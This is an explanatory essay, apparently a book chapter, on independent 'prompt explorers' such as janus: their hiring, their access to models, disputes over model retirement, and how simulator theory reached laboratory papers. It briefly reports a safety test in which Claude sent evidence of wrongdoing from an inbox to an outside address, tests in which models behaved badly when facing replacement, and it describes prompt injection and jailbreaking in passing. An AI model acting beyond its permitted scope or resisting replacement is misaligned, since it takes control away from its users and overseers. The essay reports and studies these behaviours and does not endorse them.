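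*MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective*, a review by Rocket, Gil and colleagues, describes how the organisers chose mentors. Prospective mentors filled in a form, and the programme's executives weighed how much the person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, how much the executives might learn by backing an unusual direction, how much research and mentoring experience the person had, and what the person would do without the programme's support. Degrees and journal papers were not on the list, although they could have counted towards experience. The organisers said they were spreading their bets and that some of the agendas they supported might not work out. Five of the fifteen mentors that summer were new, including janus and Nicholas Kees Dupuis, janus's co-author on *Cyborgism*.

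Scholars had a harder time getting in. The ideal applicant had done technical research, generally at postgraduate level, although the organisers encouraged others to try. Of 461 applicants, 69 got into the first phase, and 60 went on to do research. At the end, 75% of scholars still saw their publication record as an obstacle to a career in alignment. Janus had become a mentor largely because of forum posts and a tool, which suggests that people in the field were more flexible about credentials when they already knew of someone.

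The organisers also ran a workshop on exploring base models with Loom, which introduced the tool directly to a cohort of new researchers. It is harder to say how much they learned from it, or from janus. Scholars rated their mentors 8.0 out of 10 on average, but Rocket and colleagues did not publish ratings for individual mentors.

Janus was not on the list of mentors that MATS published for the following winter. We can't conclude much from this, because seven of the fifteen summer mentors were missing from that list, including established researchers such as Dan Hendrycks and Victoria Krakovna.

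### Prompt specialists who used their own names

At about the same time, two companies hired people who had become known for informal work with prompts but had always used their legal names. Riley Goodside, a data scientist, posted many GPT-3 experiments on Twitter in 2022. That September he drew wide attention to prompt injection, in which a model is given text to process, such as a passage to translate, and instead follows instructions in that text. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, soon hired him as a prompt engineer. Alex Albert started Jailbreak Chat, a website that collected jailbreaks, while he was a student at the University of Washington. Anthropic hired him in 2023.

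Albert kept posting the kind of thing that explorers post, but he could now draw on a company's internal tests. In March 2024 he described a test in which Anthropic's staff had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings among many unrelated documents and asked Claude 3 Opus about it. The model found the sentence and wrote that it seemed so out of place that someone might have put it there as a test. An outsider with the same transcript would have had to persuade readers that it was real.

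These two worked on problems with obvious commercial value, so their legal names may not have made the difference. A company that sells access to a model needs to know how strangers will hijack it or get it to break its rules, and has less immediate use for an account of what a base model is. Thebes, who later joined a research group, further complicates the comparison by having both a pseudonym and a more conventional byline, Theia Vogel.

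There is no well-known case of a large AI company hiring a prompt explorer who stayed pseudonymous. The closest is probably roon, who has posted on X under that name while working at OpenAI but is known more for commentary on the industry than for long experiments with prompts. Roon's case suggests that a large company can tolerate a pseudonymous employee. Still, the lack of a known case is weak evidence that none exists. Roon's job is public knowledge because roon talks about it, and an explorer who joined a large company and said nothing would leave no trace that an outsider could find.

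## What access to models did AI companies give them, and on what terms?

Explorers who never worked for an AI company could study only the models that companies let them use. They usually had the same access as any paying customer. A few got more, most notably the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI never released. Companies also withdrew models, and explorers objected to that more than to anything else about their access.

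### GPT-3, first through a game

In the summer of 2020, OpenAI was admitting people to the GPT-3 API from a waiting list, and everyone else had to use products built on it. Janus began with one of these products, the game AI Dungeon. Its creator, Nick Walton, warned at the time that he had taken steps to stop people from using the game as a back door to the API. He had fine-tuned the model on text adventures and blocked some tokens, and the first reply to a custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. Transcripts from the game were therefore weak evidence about GPT-3.

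OpenAI later gave janus access to the API itself, and janus built Loom on top of it. These were about the best terms an outsider ever had for this kind of work, because GPT-3 was a base model, the API returned the probabilities of likely tokens, and other users could run the same prompt and compare results. After OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021, almost anyone could use the API.

### The GPT-4 base model

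When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it offered the public only post-trained versions. It let a few outsiders use the base model for research, but there is no public list of them. That autumn, a LessWrong user who knew about the arrangement complained that they had never seen anyone discuss what the model was like. Janus replied in November with a set of notes, mostly copied from Discord messages, and explained that OpenAI had not yet given permission to share the model's outputs. At one point janus praises some lines the model wrote, but the lines are replaced with the word "redacted".

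Janus had used the model in Loom, generating four continuations of 100 tokens at a time. Often all four were technically correct and insightful, so janus chose among them mainly by the direction they took. More than half of the rejected ones still seemed worth bookmarking. Code-davinci-002, the best base model the public had been able to use, produced much more nonsense on technical subjects.

The most striking claim was that the model had worked out the main ideas of *Simulators* from a description of GPT models written in janus's voice. Earlier models had done this only with a lot of steering. OpenAI said that most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, a year before the essay came out, so the essay was probably not in the data. But janus's earlier posts on the same themes could have been, and readers couldn't judge how much the prompt had contributed without seeing it and the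 output.

Janus also reported that the model was good at inferring things about a prompt's author. Given a few careful paragraphs, it described janus well, though it tended to assume the text was from LessWrong in 2020 or 2021. Given less, it relied on stereotypes, for example by describing janus's education as more conventional than it was.

The GPT-4 base model was also harder to work with than its predecessors. When a prompt contained a contradiction, code-davinci-002 would usually work it into a stranger story, but the GPT-4 base model was more likely to go wrong. Several times it produced a complaint about the gibberish it had just written and ended the text. Janus could get earlier base models to almost any outcome by choosing among continuations, but this sometimes failed with the GPT-4 base model. Gwern suggested that a model trained on more and better text would make more confident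 predictions and infer more from small details of a prompt. That's plausible, but gwern was working from janus's description and had no outputs to check the explanation against.

Someone with access could easily have counted how often the model ended a text with a complaint, or what share of its continuations contained a factual error. Janus gave no counts, and admitted to having had only two deep, open-ended sessions with the model. Readers who trusted janus because of janus's hundreds of hours with GPT-3 were relying on much less experience here, and these were the only observations they could not check.

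Someone who lived in janus's group house that summer later recalled that it was hard to get the model to act consistently as a helpful assistant, and that an attempt to predict stock prices with it had failed. This slightly supports janus's account that the model was difficult to steer, but a housemate is not a very independent witness.

Readers also had trouble telling which model a report described. In the same discussion, gwern quoted Nathan Labenz, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release, as another person who had used the base model. But the quoted passages describe an early version that OpenAI had trained to be "purely helpful", and a post-trained model like that is very different from a base model.

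Some of the base model's writing had apparently already been published. The humorist Simon Rich had a friend at OpenAI who sent him jokes by an unreleased model, and in August 2023 Rich published some of its work in *Time*, calling the model "base4". Gwern concluded that this was the GPT-4 base model. If so, samples from it appeared in a magazine three months before janus posted notes that included none. It isn't clear whether OpenAI had approved Rich's samples, so the difference may reflect loose enforcement of its terms more than favouritism.

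Seeing the outputs would not have been enough to explain them, as janus's earlier post on mode collapse shows. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) uses the post as an example of what goes wrong when researchers know too little about a model. Janus had assumed that OpenAI trained the model with RLHF, and based explanations on that assumption. After publication, several credible sources told janus that OpenAI had not, so the explanations no longer applied. The observation still held, because anyone could buy access to the model and see the same lack of variety. With the GPT-4 base model, readers had to take both the observation and the explanation on trust.

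### The formal schemes

According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company had let selected researchers use Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. A later version of the application, from 2024, asked for the applicant's institution and role, a short research plan, links to relevant alignment work, and LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles "if you have one". A pseudonymous explorer could have skipped the profiles and sent links to forum posts, but would have relied on the reviewer recognising the pseudonym.

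OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*, a call for applications from December 2024, offered outsiders access to the company's next frontier models before release. OpenAI wanted applicants to build evaluations, or controlled demonstrations of how a model could cause serious harm, and preferred proposals that named a specific capability and the risk it posed. An explorer who planned to talk to the model for a month and see what turned up would have had a hard time writing such a proposal, although OpenAI described the access as flexible and hoped for fresh perspectives. Applications closed on 10 January 2025. OpenAI named no participants in the call, so it doesn't show whether any explorer got in.

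The companies' standing research schemes mostly offer discounts. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* promises up to $1,000 of API credit, valid for a year, on models that the public can already use. Applicants need an active affiliation with a university, another research organisation or a nonprofit that does research, and OpenAI checks that both the applicant and the institution are legitimate. An explorer's research could fit the program, since one of the questions OpenAI wants researchers to study is what objective, if any, a model is best understood as pursuing, which is close to the subject of *Simulators*. But the affiliation requirement would be a problem, at least for someone working alone under a pseudonym. Anima Labs, as a nonprofit, looks eligible, so founding it may have given janus and antra some practical advantages.

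Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes a similar grant, normally $1,000, for work on AI safety and alignment. The company says it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week and gives no reasons for rejections. The program does not cover unreleased models, which Anthropic reserves for a very small number of testing partners.

A $1,000 grant is better suited to a short experiment than to years of conversation, because a program normally sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Antra reported putting about a billion tokens through various Claude models in 18 months. At Claude 3 Opus's price of $15 per million input tokens, that would cost about $15,000, so $1,000 would cover a little over a month. Antra's actual bill was presumably lower, since some of those tokens went to cheaper models.

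Other recent offers have favored institutions more strongly. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that academics who join OpenAI's new scheme can use its most advanced models free through 2027 and invite four collaborators, but only from their own institution. For a time in 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos models to vetted members of Project Glasswing, its cybersecurity initiative, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Most explorers could therefore read the system card for Mythos Preview but could not try the model. The Anthropic Fellows Program is more open to people without credentials. It began as six months of funded, mentored safety research for 10 to 15 people, and Anthropic said it wanted to support talented people whatever their previous experience. But fellows work on the company's priorities with a mentor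 from the company, so the program is more like a job than an offer of model access.

Even paying customers have less control over the newer models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* records that the version of its API dated 21 October 2026 no longer accepts temperature or the other settings that control how the software picks tokens. Earlier API versions still let users change these settings on older Claude models, but not on Claude 4.7 and later ones. Few businesses will mind, but an explorer cannot ask the newer models the same question at several temperatures, which is a simple way to find out whether an odd answer is a fluke or a strong tendency.

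### Outside testers

AI companies do not seem to have credited explorers with testing models before release. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 names dozens of testers, including Labenz, but none is a known pseudonymous explorer. Anthropic's Claude 4 system card describes outside tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could have welfare. It does not list an independent explorer as a tester, even though it covers conversations between copies of Claude, which explorers had been posting about. No later card is known to credit one either. Some explorers could have helped informally without credit, but there is no way to tell.

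The terms are clearer for people who test a model's safeguards. Getting a model to break its rules usually violates the company's terms of use, and Anthropic does not exempt researchers in its access scheme. It does run a bug bounty that pays people who report ways around its safeguards, and someone who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. OpenAI also holds its grant recipients to its usage policy, and tells researchers who think it has wrongly suspended them to appeal.

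Bounties suit people without credentials, because the company can test a report without having to trust the person who sent it. They are less suited to someone like Pliny the Liberator, the best-known pseudonymous jailbreaker, who built a following by posting results in public. Companies that pay for reports of flaws generally expect the finder to keep quiet at first, and they usually need a legal identity to make the payment. Anthropic exempts people from some of its rules only if its staff can vouch for them. This is sensible, but it means explorers who know an employee can get an exemption that they couldn't get by filling out a form.

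### How OpenAI retired code-davinci-002

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex models, including code-davinci-002, that Thursday. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* found 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. Researchers who wanted to check those results would need the same model, because a different result from a newer one could mean either that the paper was wrong or that the models differed.

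OpenAI recommended its GPT-3.5 chat models as a replacement for code-davinci-002. Switching was an inconvenience for programmers, perhaps a minor one, but the chat models were no substitute for explorers, because they had gone through post-training and code-davinci-002, despite its name, was a base model.

After complaints, OpenAI promised to keep the model available to researchers. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes the explanation: "We didn't realize how much people liked this model." People would have to apply, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not said who counted as a researcher or how long the access would last. The access lasted at least ten weeks, since OpenAI was still running the model on 2 June, when its *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure. Later that year, OpenAI told developers that it would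 replace its older GPT-3 models with new base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, by 4 January 2024.

Explorers also lost something here, but there is little reason to think they changed OpenAI's mind, since a hundred academic papers and many annoyed programmers are enough to explain the change.

### The dispute over Claude 3 Opus

Explorers more plausibly had an influence in the case of Claude 3 Opus, which many of them considered unlike any other model. On 30 June 2025 Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on 5 January 2026. From the start, it planned to let subscribers to claude.ai, its chat website, keep using the model there and to let researchers apply to use it through the external access scheme.

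In an analysis of the costs published soon afterwards, antra accepted that Anthropic had a real problem. Antra estimated that a group of 32 graphics processors could run the model for about 20 conversations at once. That would be enough for about 250 people who used it as heavily as antra did, if they used it at unrelated times. Because these users live in similar time zones and get excited about the same things, antra lowered the estimate to about 25, with hour-long outages a couple of times a week.

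Large automated experiments were a bigger problem. Antra estimated that repeating one well-known study of Claude 3 Opus would take 80,000 requests and tie up the whole group of processors for 13 hours. The number of requests seems to be a mistake, since the post describes about 20 versions of the experiment with 400 samples each, which makes 8,000. If the smaller number is right, Claude 3 Opus would have been easier to keep available than antra thought.

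Antra proposed treating conversation separately. Anyone could sign up without review, pay the normal price and send about five requests a minute. If too many people wanted to join, Anthropic could admit one or two hundred a week from a waiting list. In the longer run, an independent nonprofit could look after retired models and run them for researchers. The short-term part looks quite reasonable, because by antra's figures slow, paid conversation would cover its own costs. But those figures rested on guesses about the model's size and Anthropic's discounts, which only Anthropic could check.

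Tessera and Janus (2025) made a broader case in *On Deprecations* on 27 December, nine days before the retirement date. They argued that companies should not retire models while nobody knows whether models have moral status, or whether treating them cooperatively would make them safer. They considered a model partially retired if people had to go through a cumbersome approval process to use it. They also thought that keeping a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, was not enough, because a stored model has no conversations. As a lesser measure, they suggested retiring models only when demand fell too low to support them. They revised the document in April 2026, so some of its arguments may have been added after Anthropic's decision.

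In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. It gave four reasons: some models had behaved badly in tests when faced with replacement, some users were attached to particular models, researchers could still learn from old models, and models might conceivably have welfare. Explorers had been making versions of all four arguments, but Anthropic credited no explorers, and its evidence for the first came from its own tests.

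After the retirement, Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* confirmed that all paying claude.ai users would keep access to the model. Others could request API access, which the company intended to grant liberally. Anthropic also gave the model a newsletter, because it had said in its retirement interview that it wanted to keep sharing its "musings and reflections". The company said it chose this model partly because many users and researchers, inside and outside Anthropic, found it compelling. That group includes explorers, but also many other people.

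Most of this access was already in the June plan. The visible changes are that Anthropic promised to be generous with API requests, stopped requiring applicants to be researchers, and added the newsletter, which antra hadn't asked for. Anthropic did not adopt sign-up without review, and neither post mentions an outside foundation. Explorers' enthusiasm for the model may have helped bring about the exceptions in the June plan, though nobody at Anthropic has said so on the record. If it did, that was a more important influence than anything they achieved by arguing afterwards.

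Anthropic's treatment of other models suggests that explorers had limited leverage. It retired Claude 3 Sonnet in July 2025 without a similar exception. One of that model's admirers wrote to Kyle Fish, who works on model welfare at Anthropic, but had to guess his email address and doubted that the letter had reached him. In 2026 a petition to save Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited janus as an authority on the personalities of models, but Anthropic retired the model on 30 November, the date it had announced two months before. Anthropic now promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. It hopes to bring past models back at some point, which its commitment to keep their weights leaves possible, but it has set no date.

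### How access shapes the choice of questions

Academics with ordinary credentials have had many of the same problems. For their 2023 study, Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 AI researchers and examined 66 papers on AI safety. Of the 37 papers by company researchers, 26 relied entirely on models that their own organisations had built. Of the 18 academic papers, only one did, while ten used models with public weights, five used an API, and two used a mixture.

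Seven interviewees, all mainly academics, said that access often decided whether a project went ahead. One described "entire projects" that the lab might have pursued but dropped for others that avoided the problem. Eight complained that companies disclosed too little about their models for researchers to draw firm conclusions, and janus had the same problem. A dozen interviews can't establish how common this is, and people may blame access for projects that would have failed anyway. But the papers, which don't depend on anyone's memory, show the same pattern.

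Research on the internals of models needs the deepest access, but in 2023 lack of access was not yet holding it back, because most of it used very small models. Researchers who only needed to send prompts and read replies, as explorers mostly do, could do a lot through a public API. Explorers had particular trouble with the loss of old models and the shortage of good base models. Bucknall and Trager recommended that companies keep old versions running for research and provide related models that differ in only one respect, such as the amount of post-training. An explorer able to compare the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 could have shown what post-training changed instead of inferring it. Bucknall and Trager also proposed giving the most sensitive access only to trusted researchers, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, and acknowledged that someone would then have to decide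 what counts as research.

Models with public weights avoid most of these restrictions, but they can be expensive. In 2024 gwern argued that academics should stop relying on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, because the company did not explain what it did, and should use Meta's Llama 3 405B instead. Another commenter replied that fully retraining a model of that size would take about a hundred top-end GPUs. Chatting with it takes far fewer, so Llama suited explorers better than people who wanted to train models.

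Janus's work has moved from base models to the personalities and welfare of assistants. The person who collected janus's early essays into a book attributes this to the rise of post-training, which made the old ideas a worse fit for the models everyone was using. Access may also have contributed to the shift. Janus could not publish outputs from the strongest base model janus had used by the end of 2023, but when Claude 3 Opus came out the following March, anyone with a credit card could talk to it and post the results the same day.

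## How did simulator theory get from a forum post into laboratory papers?

Janus worked out simulator theory on GPT-3, a base model that almost anyone could pay to use by late 2021, so sceptics could test the theory on the same model. Janus published it in the essay *Simulators* in September 2022. By the end of 2023, *Nature* had published a paper that drew on the essay, and in 2026 Anthropic researchers cited it in their account of what an AI assistant is. The researchers who took up the idea all altered it, and some might have reached it without janus.

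### What the essay argued

The argument begins with how developers train a base model. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. Suppose that after some phrase people write "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that predicts exactly those odds has an average loss of about 0.61. A model that puts 99% on "tea" and 1% on "coffee" has an average loss of about 1.39, because its loss is high whenever the next word is "coffee". Training therefore favours accurate probabilities, whatever the text is about.

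Software produces text by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the prompt and running the model again. Janus compared this loop to physics. Someone who knows the laws of physics can work out, step by step, what would probably follow from a starting state. A base model does roughly the same for the situation a prompt describes. Janus called such a model a simulator, and the people and things in its text simulacra.

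Janus thought people were wrong to take one bad answer from GPT-3 as a measure of what the model could do. A different prompt might have produced a simulacrum that got the answer right. The mistake was much like concluding from a student's failed exam that the laws of physics don't know the course material, because those laws governed the movement of the student's pen.

The essay was mainly a reply to a classification of advanced AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out in 2014. Alexander explains three of the categories using the example of global warming. An agent with the goal of stopping it would get to work without further orders. A genie would send an angry letter to the coal industry if someone told it to, and then wait. An oracle would answer questions about how best to stop it. Another category, tools, covers systems that do one specific job, as Google Maps does.

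With the right prompt, GPT-3 can behave like an oracle or an agent, so janus thought it was neither. Training an oracle would mean rewarding true answers, but training a base model rewards likely ones, so if people usually get a fact wrong, the best prediction is the wrong answer. A base model also doesn't have one goal, as an agent would. It can write both a villain and the detective who catches him, and either character can disappear when the scene changes.

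Janus generalized this into the prediction orthogonality thesis, which holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any level of skill up to the limit of its own ability. This mattered for safety because much of the theory of AI risk was about agents that resist being switched off so that they can achieve their goals. Gwern had remarked that heavy users of GPT-3 start to see it as an agent that only cares about playing roles, a description Janus thought was misleading. An agent that cared about predicting text would have reasons to make text more predictable, or to stop people from shutting it down, but a base model's training never rewards it for the consequences of what it writes.

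Janus contrasted this with an image generator trained to fool a second model that checked for fakes. It drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, because it was bad at drawing hands. A base model can't avoid difficult cases this way, since in training it has to predict whatever token comes next.

The argument assumes that the model has learned to predict and has not picked up some other goal. Janus stated this assumption and listed ways to test it among the questions for later work.

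### One model, two authors

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) illustrate the idea in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They prompted text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, with the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". The model continued with an article explaining that there is no single solution. When they put "ARC Technical Report" (ARC is the Alignment Research Center) before the title, the model wrote in an introduction that the report presented a full solution.

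They ran both prompts at a temperature of zero, at which the software always takes the likeliest token, so random sampling did not cause the difference. Both were first attempts. According to simulator theory, the model was continuing two documents with different imagined authors. Someone who uses the first title today is probably explaining the problem to beginners, while a research group's technical report is more likely to make the claim in its title. If GPT-3.5 were instead a single agent with its own opinions, the three extra words would have changed its mind about whether anyone had solved alignment.

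One weakness of the example is that the model had been through post-training. Hubinger and colleagues also tried a base model, davinci, which mostly repeated itself at temperature zero but also seemed to treat the bare title as unlikely to introduce a real solution. The longer prompt changed what the imagined ARC author claimed, but that author only announced a solution, and there is no sign that the prompt got any more knowledge out of the model.

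### Conditioning a model of the world

Evan Hubinger and Johannes Treutlein, who helped write the paper, had commented on drafts of *Simulators*. The paper is dated January 2023, four months after janus's post. Hubinger had started the research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, but was working at Anthropic by then.

Hubinger and colleagues quoted janus's prediction orthogonality thesis and called it basically right. It was one of their two reasons for thinking that people could use predictive models safely. They also borrowed the phrase "multiverse generators" from a 2021 post by janus, which described language models this way because each prompt selects a different branch of possible text.

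"Conditioning Predictive Models" revised simulator theory's account of what happens inside a language model. It describes the language model as having a model of the world and predicting what a kind of camera will record. The camera is the whole process by which events become training data, in which someone writes about them, a website publishes the text, and a developer collects and filters it. A prompt is then evidence about what the camera saw, and the model infers what the world must be like to have produced it. Suppose the prompt reports that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he had gone home to his family, but if it had information that he grew up there, it might infer that there had been an earthquake.

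The paper lists "a simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans" as a rival to this view. It rejects the idea that a capable model simulates one person at a time, because what people write depends on what is happening around them. This is mostly consistent with janus, who had also argued that a base model imitates "the behavior of a universe" rather than that of a single person.

Hubinger and colleagues differed from Janus mainly in their purpose. Janus was exploring what such models could produce, while they wanted a safe way to get useful work out of them. They proposed having a model predict the research that humans would write. They worried most that a prompt for unusually brilliant research could lead the model to predict what a dangerous AI would write. They also considered prompting for research from the future, but found signs that models treat such text as fiction. When they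 asked text-davinci-002 whether newspaper articles were genuine, it often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates. The effect was erratic, and the model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100.

There is good evidence that janus supplied one premise of this paper, but much less reason to think the paper depended on janus, because it started from earlier work by Paul Christiano and others on a model that predicts what cameras will show.

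### Role-play in *Nature*

Murray Shanahan, who worked at DeepMind and Imperial College London, brought the idea to a much wider scientific audience. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) mainly concerns how people talk about chatbots. People naturally say that a chatbot believes or wants something, which can mislead if taken literally. Shanahan and his coauthors proposed saying instead that the chatbot plays a character who believes or wants it.

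They cited janus for the more exact version, in which the model is a simulator that maintains many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on. They called this set of characters a superposition, a word janus had used only in passing, and explained it with the game of Twenty Questions. If a person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then questions it, the chatbot can play without choosing an object, as long as each answer is consistent with the earlier ones. It might finally name a toaster, then name a kettle if the user regenerates that last answer. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one each time. The paper noted that a chatbot could easily avoid this problem by recording its choice in hidden notes, as many newer models could.

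They also suggested how to tell different kinds of false statement apart. Regenerated answers should vary widely if the model is making something up, but mostly agree if it's playing an honest character with outdated information. A model trained before the 2022 World Cup, for example, might keep saying that France were the champions. A model playing a dishonest car dealer might also give any one buyer consistent answers, but someone could catch it lying by posing as two buyers with different knowledge. The paper did not test these proposals.

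Shanahan and colleagues left out the prediction orthogonality thesis and most of janus's speculation about very powerful predictors. They agreed with janus that there is no hidden actor with its own agenda, and wrote that it is "role-play all the way down". But they did not find this very reassuring, because a chatbot that plays a character afraid of being shut down could do real harm if it had access to email or a bank account.

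They limited their claims to base models and admitted that fine-tuning might blur the line between simulator and character. This was a serious gap, since by then most people were using post-trained models.

When Shanahan and colleagues published the paper in *Nature* in November 2023, janus was glad but surprised, because neither it nor *Simulators* seemed to make the kind of claim academics usually consider substantial. The *Nature* paper gave later writers a source with more conventional credentials to cite. In *Large Language Models*, an overview of his research, Shanahan says the role-play approach "draws heavily" on janus's post. The overview also mentions his 2024 paper "Simulacra as Conscious Exotica", which uses janus's word in its title and in which he asks whether a convincing imitation of consciousness could gradually become real consciousness.

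### From any character to one assistant

In *The Void*, nostalgebraist (2025) then applied the distinction between a model and the characters it plays to the assistant, the character that companies had trained their models to play. In 2021, before anyone had used a real assistant of this kind, Anthropic researchers had made a rudimentary one by showing a base model fourteen sample conversations in which an AI was helpful. According to Jake Eaton's summary in his interview with Bowman and Fish, nostalgebraist argued that the character began as science fiction for safety research. In this account, nobody ever properly defined the character, so the model has to fill the gap with whatever it can infer from its training data, including what people have written about AI.

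Eaton traced this line of thinking back to *Simulators*, but nostalgebraist had also influenced Janus. Janus's essay quotes nostalgebraist on why standard tests underestimated GPT-3. Nostalgebraist had compared the tests to measuring an alien's intelligence while it was drunk and playing eight games of chess. The two writers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence for their view than it would be if they had worked independently.

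*The Void* got a quick response from people at Anthropic. In June 2025, nostalgebraist posted a link to it on LessWrong that drew more than a hundred comments, including one from Sam Marks of Anthropic and one from janus. Another commenter, evhub, agreed with almost everything except the idea that discussing future alignment problems has a substantial effect.

In the *Asterisk* interview, Bowman thought that nostalgebraist's view probably seemed more obvious inside AI companies, where staff can watch training turn a model that will play any character into one that feels coherent. Fish found it helpful to remember that users see only a small part of the behaviour a model could produce.

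Bowman also saw something like role-play in safety tests. In one he described, Claude found evidence of serious wrongdoing in someone's inbox and sent it to an obviously made-up address for an "investigative reporter". He pointed out that the model knows this is not how to reach a journalist. To him this looked more like writing science fiction than real behaviour, so the test was a weaker guide to what Claude would actually do.

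Fish thought people could easily take the frame too far. If a character is hard to dislodge and predicts both what the system writes and what it does with tools, it may be an agent in its own right, and calling it a simulated character is too simple. Eaton saw a different problem in applying the frame to Claude's occasional remarks that a test scenario is fictional. To describe these remarks as role-play, one has to imagine Claude playing an assistant that thinks the user wants it to notice the fiction.

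*Simulators* allowed for simulacra that are agents, so Fish's objection doesn't refute it. But janus had described characters that appear and disappear with the prompt, and companies have since worked hard to make one character persist.

### Anthropic's version

In *The persona selection model*, published in February 2026, Marks and two colleagues argue that post-training selects and refines one of the many characters a base model can simulate. They call this lasting character the Assistant. They write "We claim no originality for the ideas presented here" and list six predecessors, including janus, Hubinger and colleagues, Shanahan and colleagues, and nostalgebraist.

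They did make the idea easier to test, by treating each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like. In a simple form, this is Bayes' rule:

*P*(character | behaviour) ∝ *P*(behaviour | character) × *P*(character)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially puts the chance that the Assistant is honest at 95% and malicious at 5%. An honest assistant would slip a security flaw into someone's code 1% of the time, and a malicious one 60% of the time. After one example of such code, the chance that the Assistant is malicious rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.0095), or about 76%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have supplied it, so the chance of malice would have stayed near 5%.

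Real models show a similar pattern. Other researchers had found that training a model to write insecure code could lead it to say, in unrelated conversations, that it wanted to harm people. When they changed the training prompts so that users asked for insecure code, this mostly stopped. Marks and colleagues did not think that training works exactly like Bayes' rule, but the theory explains a result that otherwise looks strange.

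They also cite studies of models' internal activity. One found a pattern in GPT-4o that drives this kind of misbehaviour and is also active when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters. *Simulators* included no such evidence, because janus had worked only from models' outputs.

The biggest change is that Marks and colleagues left open whether the simulator is neutral. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, and they compare it to the laws of physics, as janus had. At the other extreme, the model is like the shoggoth from the meme, which has alien goals and only pretends to be the Assistant. In between, the model has a simple mechanism for switching between characters, perhaps to keep the user engaged, even though no single character has that goal.

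One of their experiments seems to count against the operating-system view. They wrote messages in which a user offers Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harmless task or a harmful one, depending on a coin toss, and had the model finish the user's sentence. In one case it gave "heads", which led to the harmless task, a probability of 88%, and "tails" 1%. They found the same tendency across 50 versions of the prompt, while the base model usually stayed close to even odds, as a neutral simulator of a fair coin would. The Assistant's preferences therefore seem to have influenced text that the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. On the other hand, when they gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a programming file, much as a base model might. They don't think such results settle the matter.

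The theory is also relevant to the disagreement over *The Void*. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and cite an experiment in which extra descriptions of badly behaved AIs made the assistant behave worse. This supports nostalgebraist's concern that models learn from what people write about AI, although the ordinary amount of writing about AI risk may have a much smaller effect than the descriptions the researchers deliberately added.

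Marks and colleagues had not noticed the theory becoming less useful as companies did more post-training during 2025. Two months later nostalgebraist wrote in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* that assistants' characters seemed to be getting less coherent even as the models became more capable. Researchers could test both impressions by measuring, across several generations of models, how well a model's character in one setting predicts its behaviour in another.

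### Which part would be the mind?

Philosophers have used the same ideas to ask what a mind in a language model would be, if there is one. Candidates include the model itself, a particular piece of hardware, and the model as it runs in a single conversation. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) cites janus and Shanahan and describes the simulator view as an early account of how models adopt characters. It points out that this view can seem to leave no candidate, because the model is too unlike an individual and the characters are too short-lived.

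They think this conclusion is too hasty given newer research, including the work on personas. If researchers can find stable internal patterns behind a character, the character could help define a mind, either within one conversation or across many. They therefore add two such candidates to the list, but still take seriously the view that a mind would be the model running in one conversation.

Beckmann and Butlin also engage with janus on a technical point. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had argued that little more than the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next. They reply that a model carries over much more through attention, the mechanism by which it uses information from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions. They note that janus had used the term "KV streams" for something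 similar in 2025, and explain why they prefer "attention streams". This discussion of janus's term is better evidence that they had read janus closely than a name in a list would be.

### How new was it?

*Simulators* quotes several people who had already said similar things. Soon after GPT-3 came out in 2020, the philosopher David Chalmers compared it to a chameleon that could take the form of many agents, or an engine that could drive them. Janus later added a note crediting the paper "Social Simulacra" as the first published work janus had seen that discussed GPT in these terms. Anthropic's fourteen sample conversations from 2021 show that its researchers were already getting a base model to play an assistant, whether or not they described it as simulation.

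Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT whom Marks and colleagues cite alongside janus, made the most similar academic argument. His paper "Language Models as Agent Models" argues that language models learn to represent the beliefs and goals of the people who wrote their training text. It came out at a conference in December 2022, three months after janus posted *Simulators*. Such conferences usually require papers months in advance, so Andreas had probably worked out the argument before janus's post appeared.

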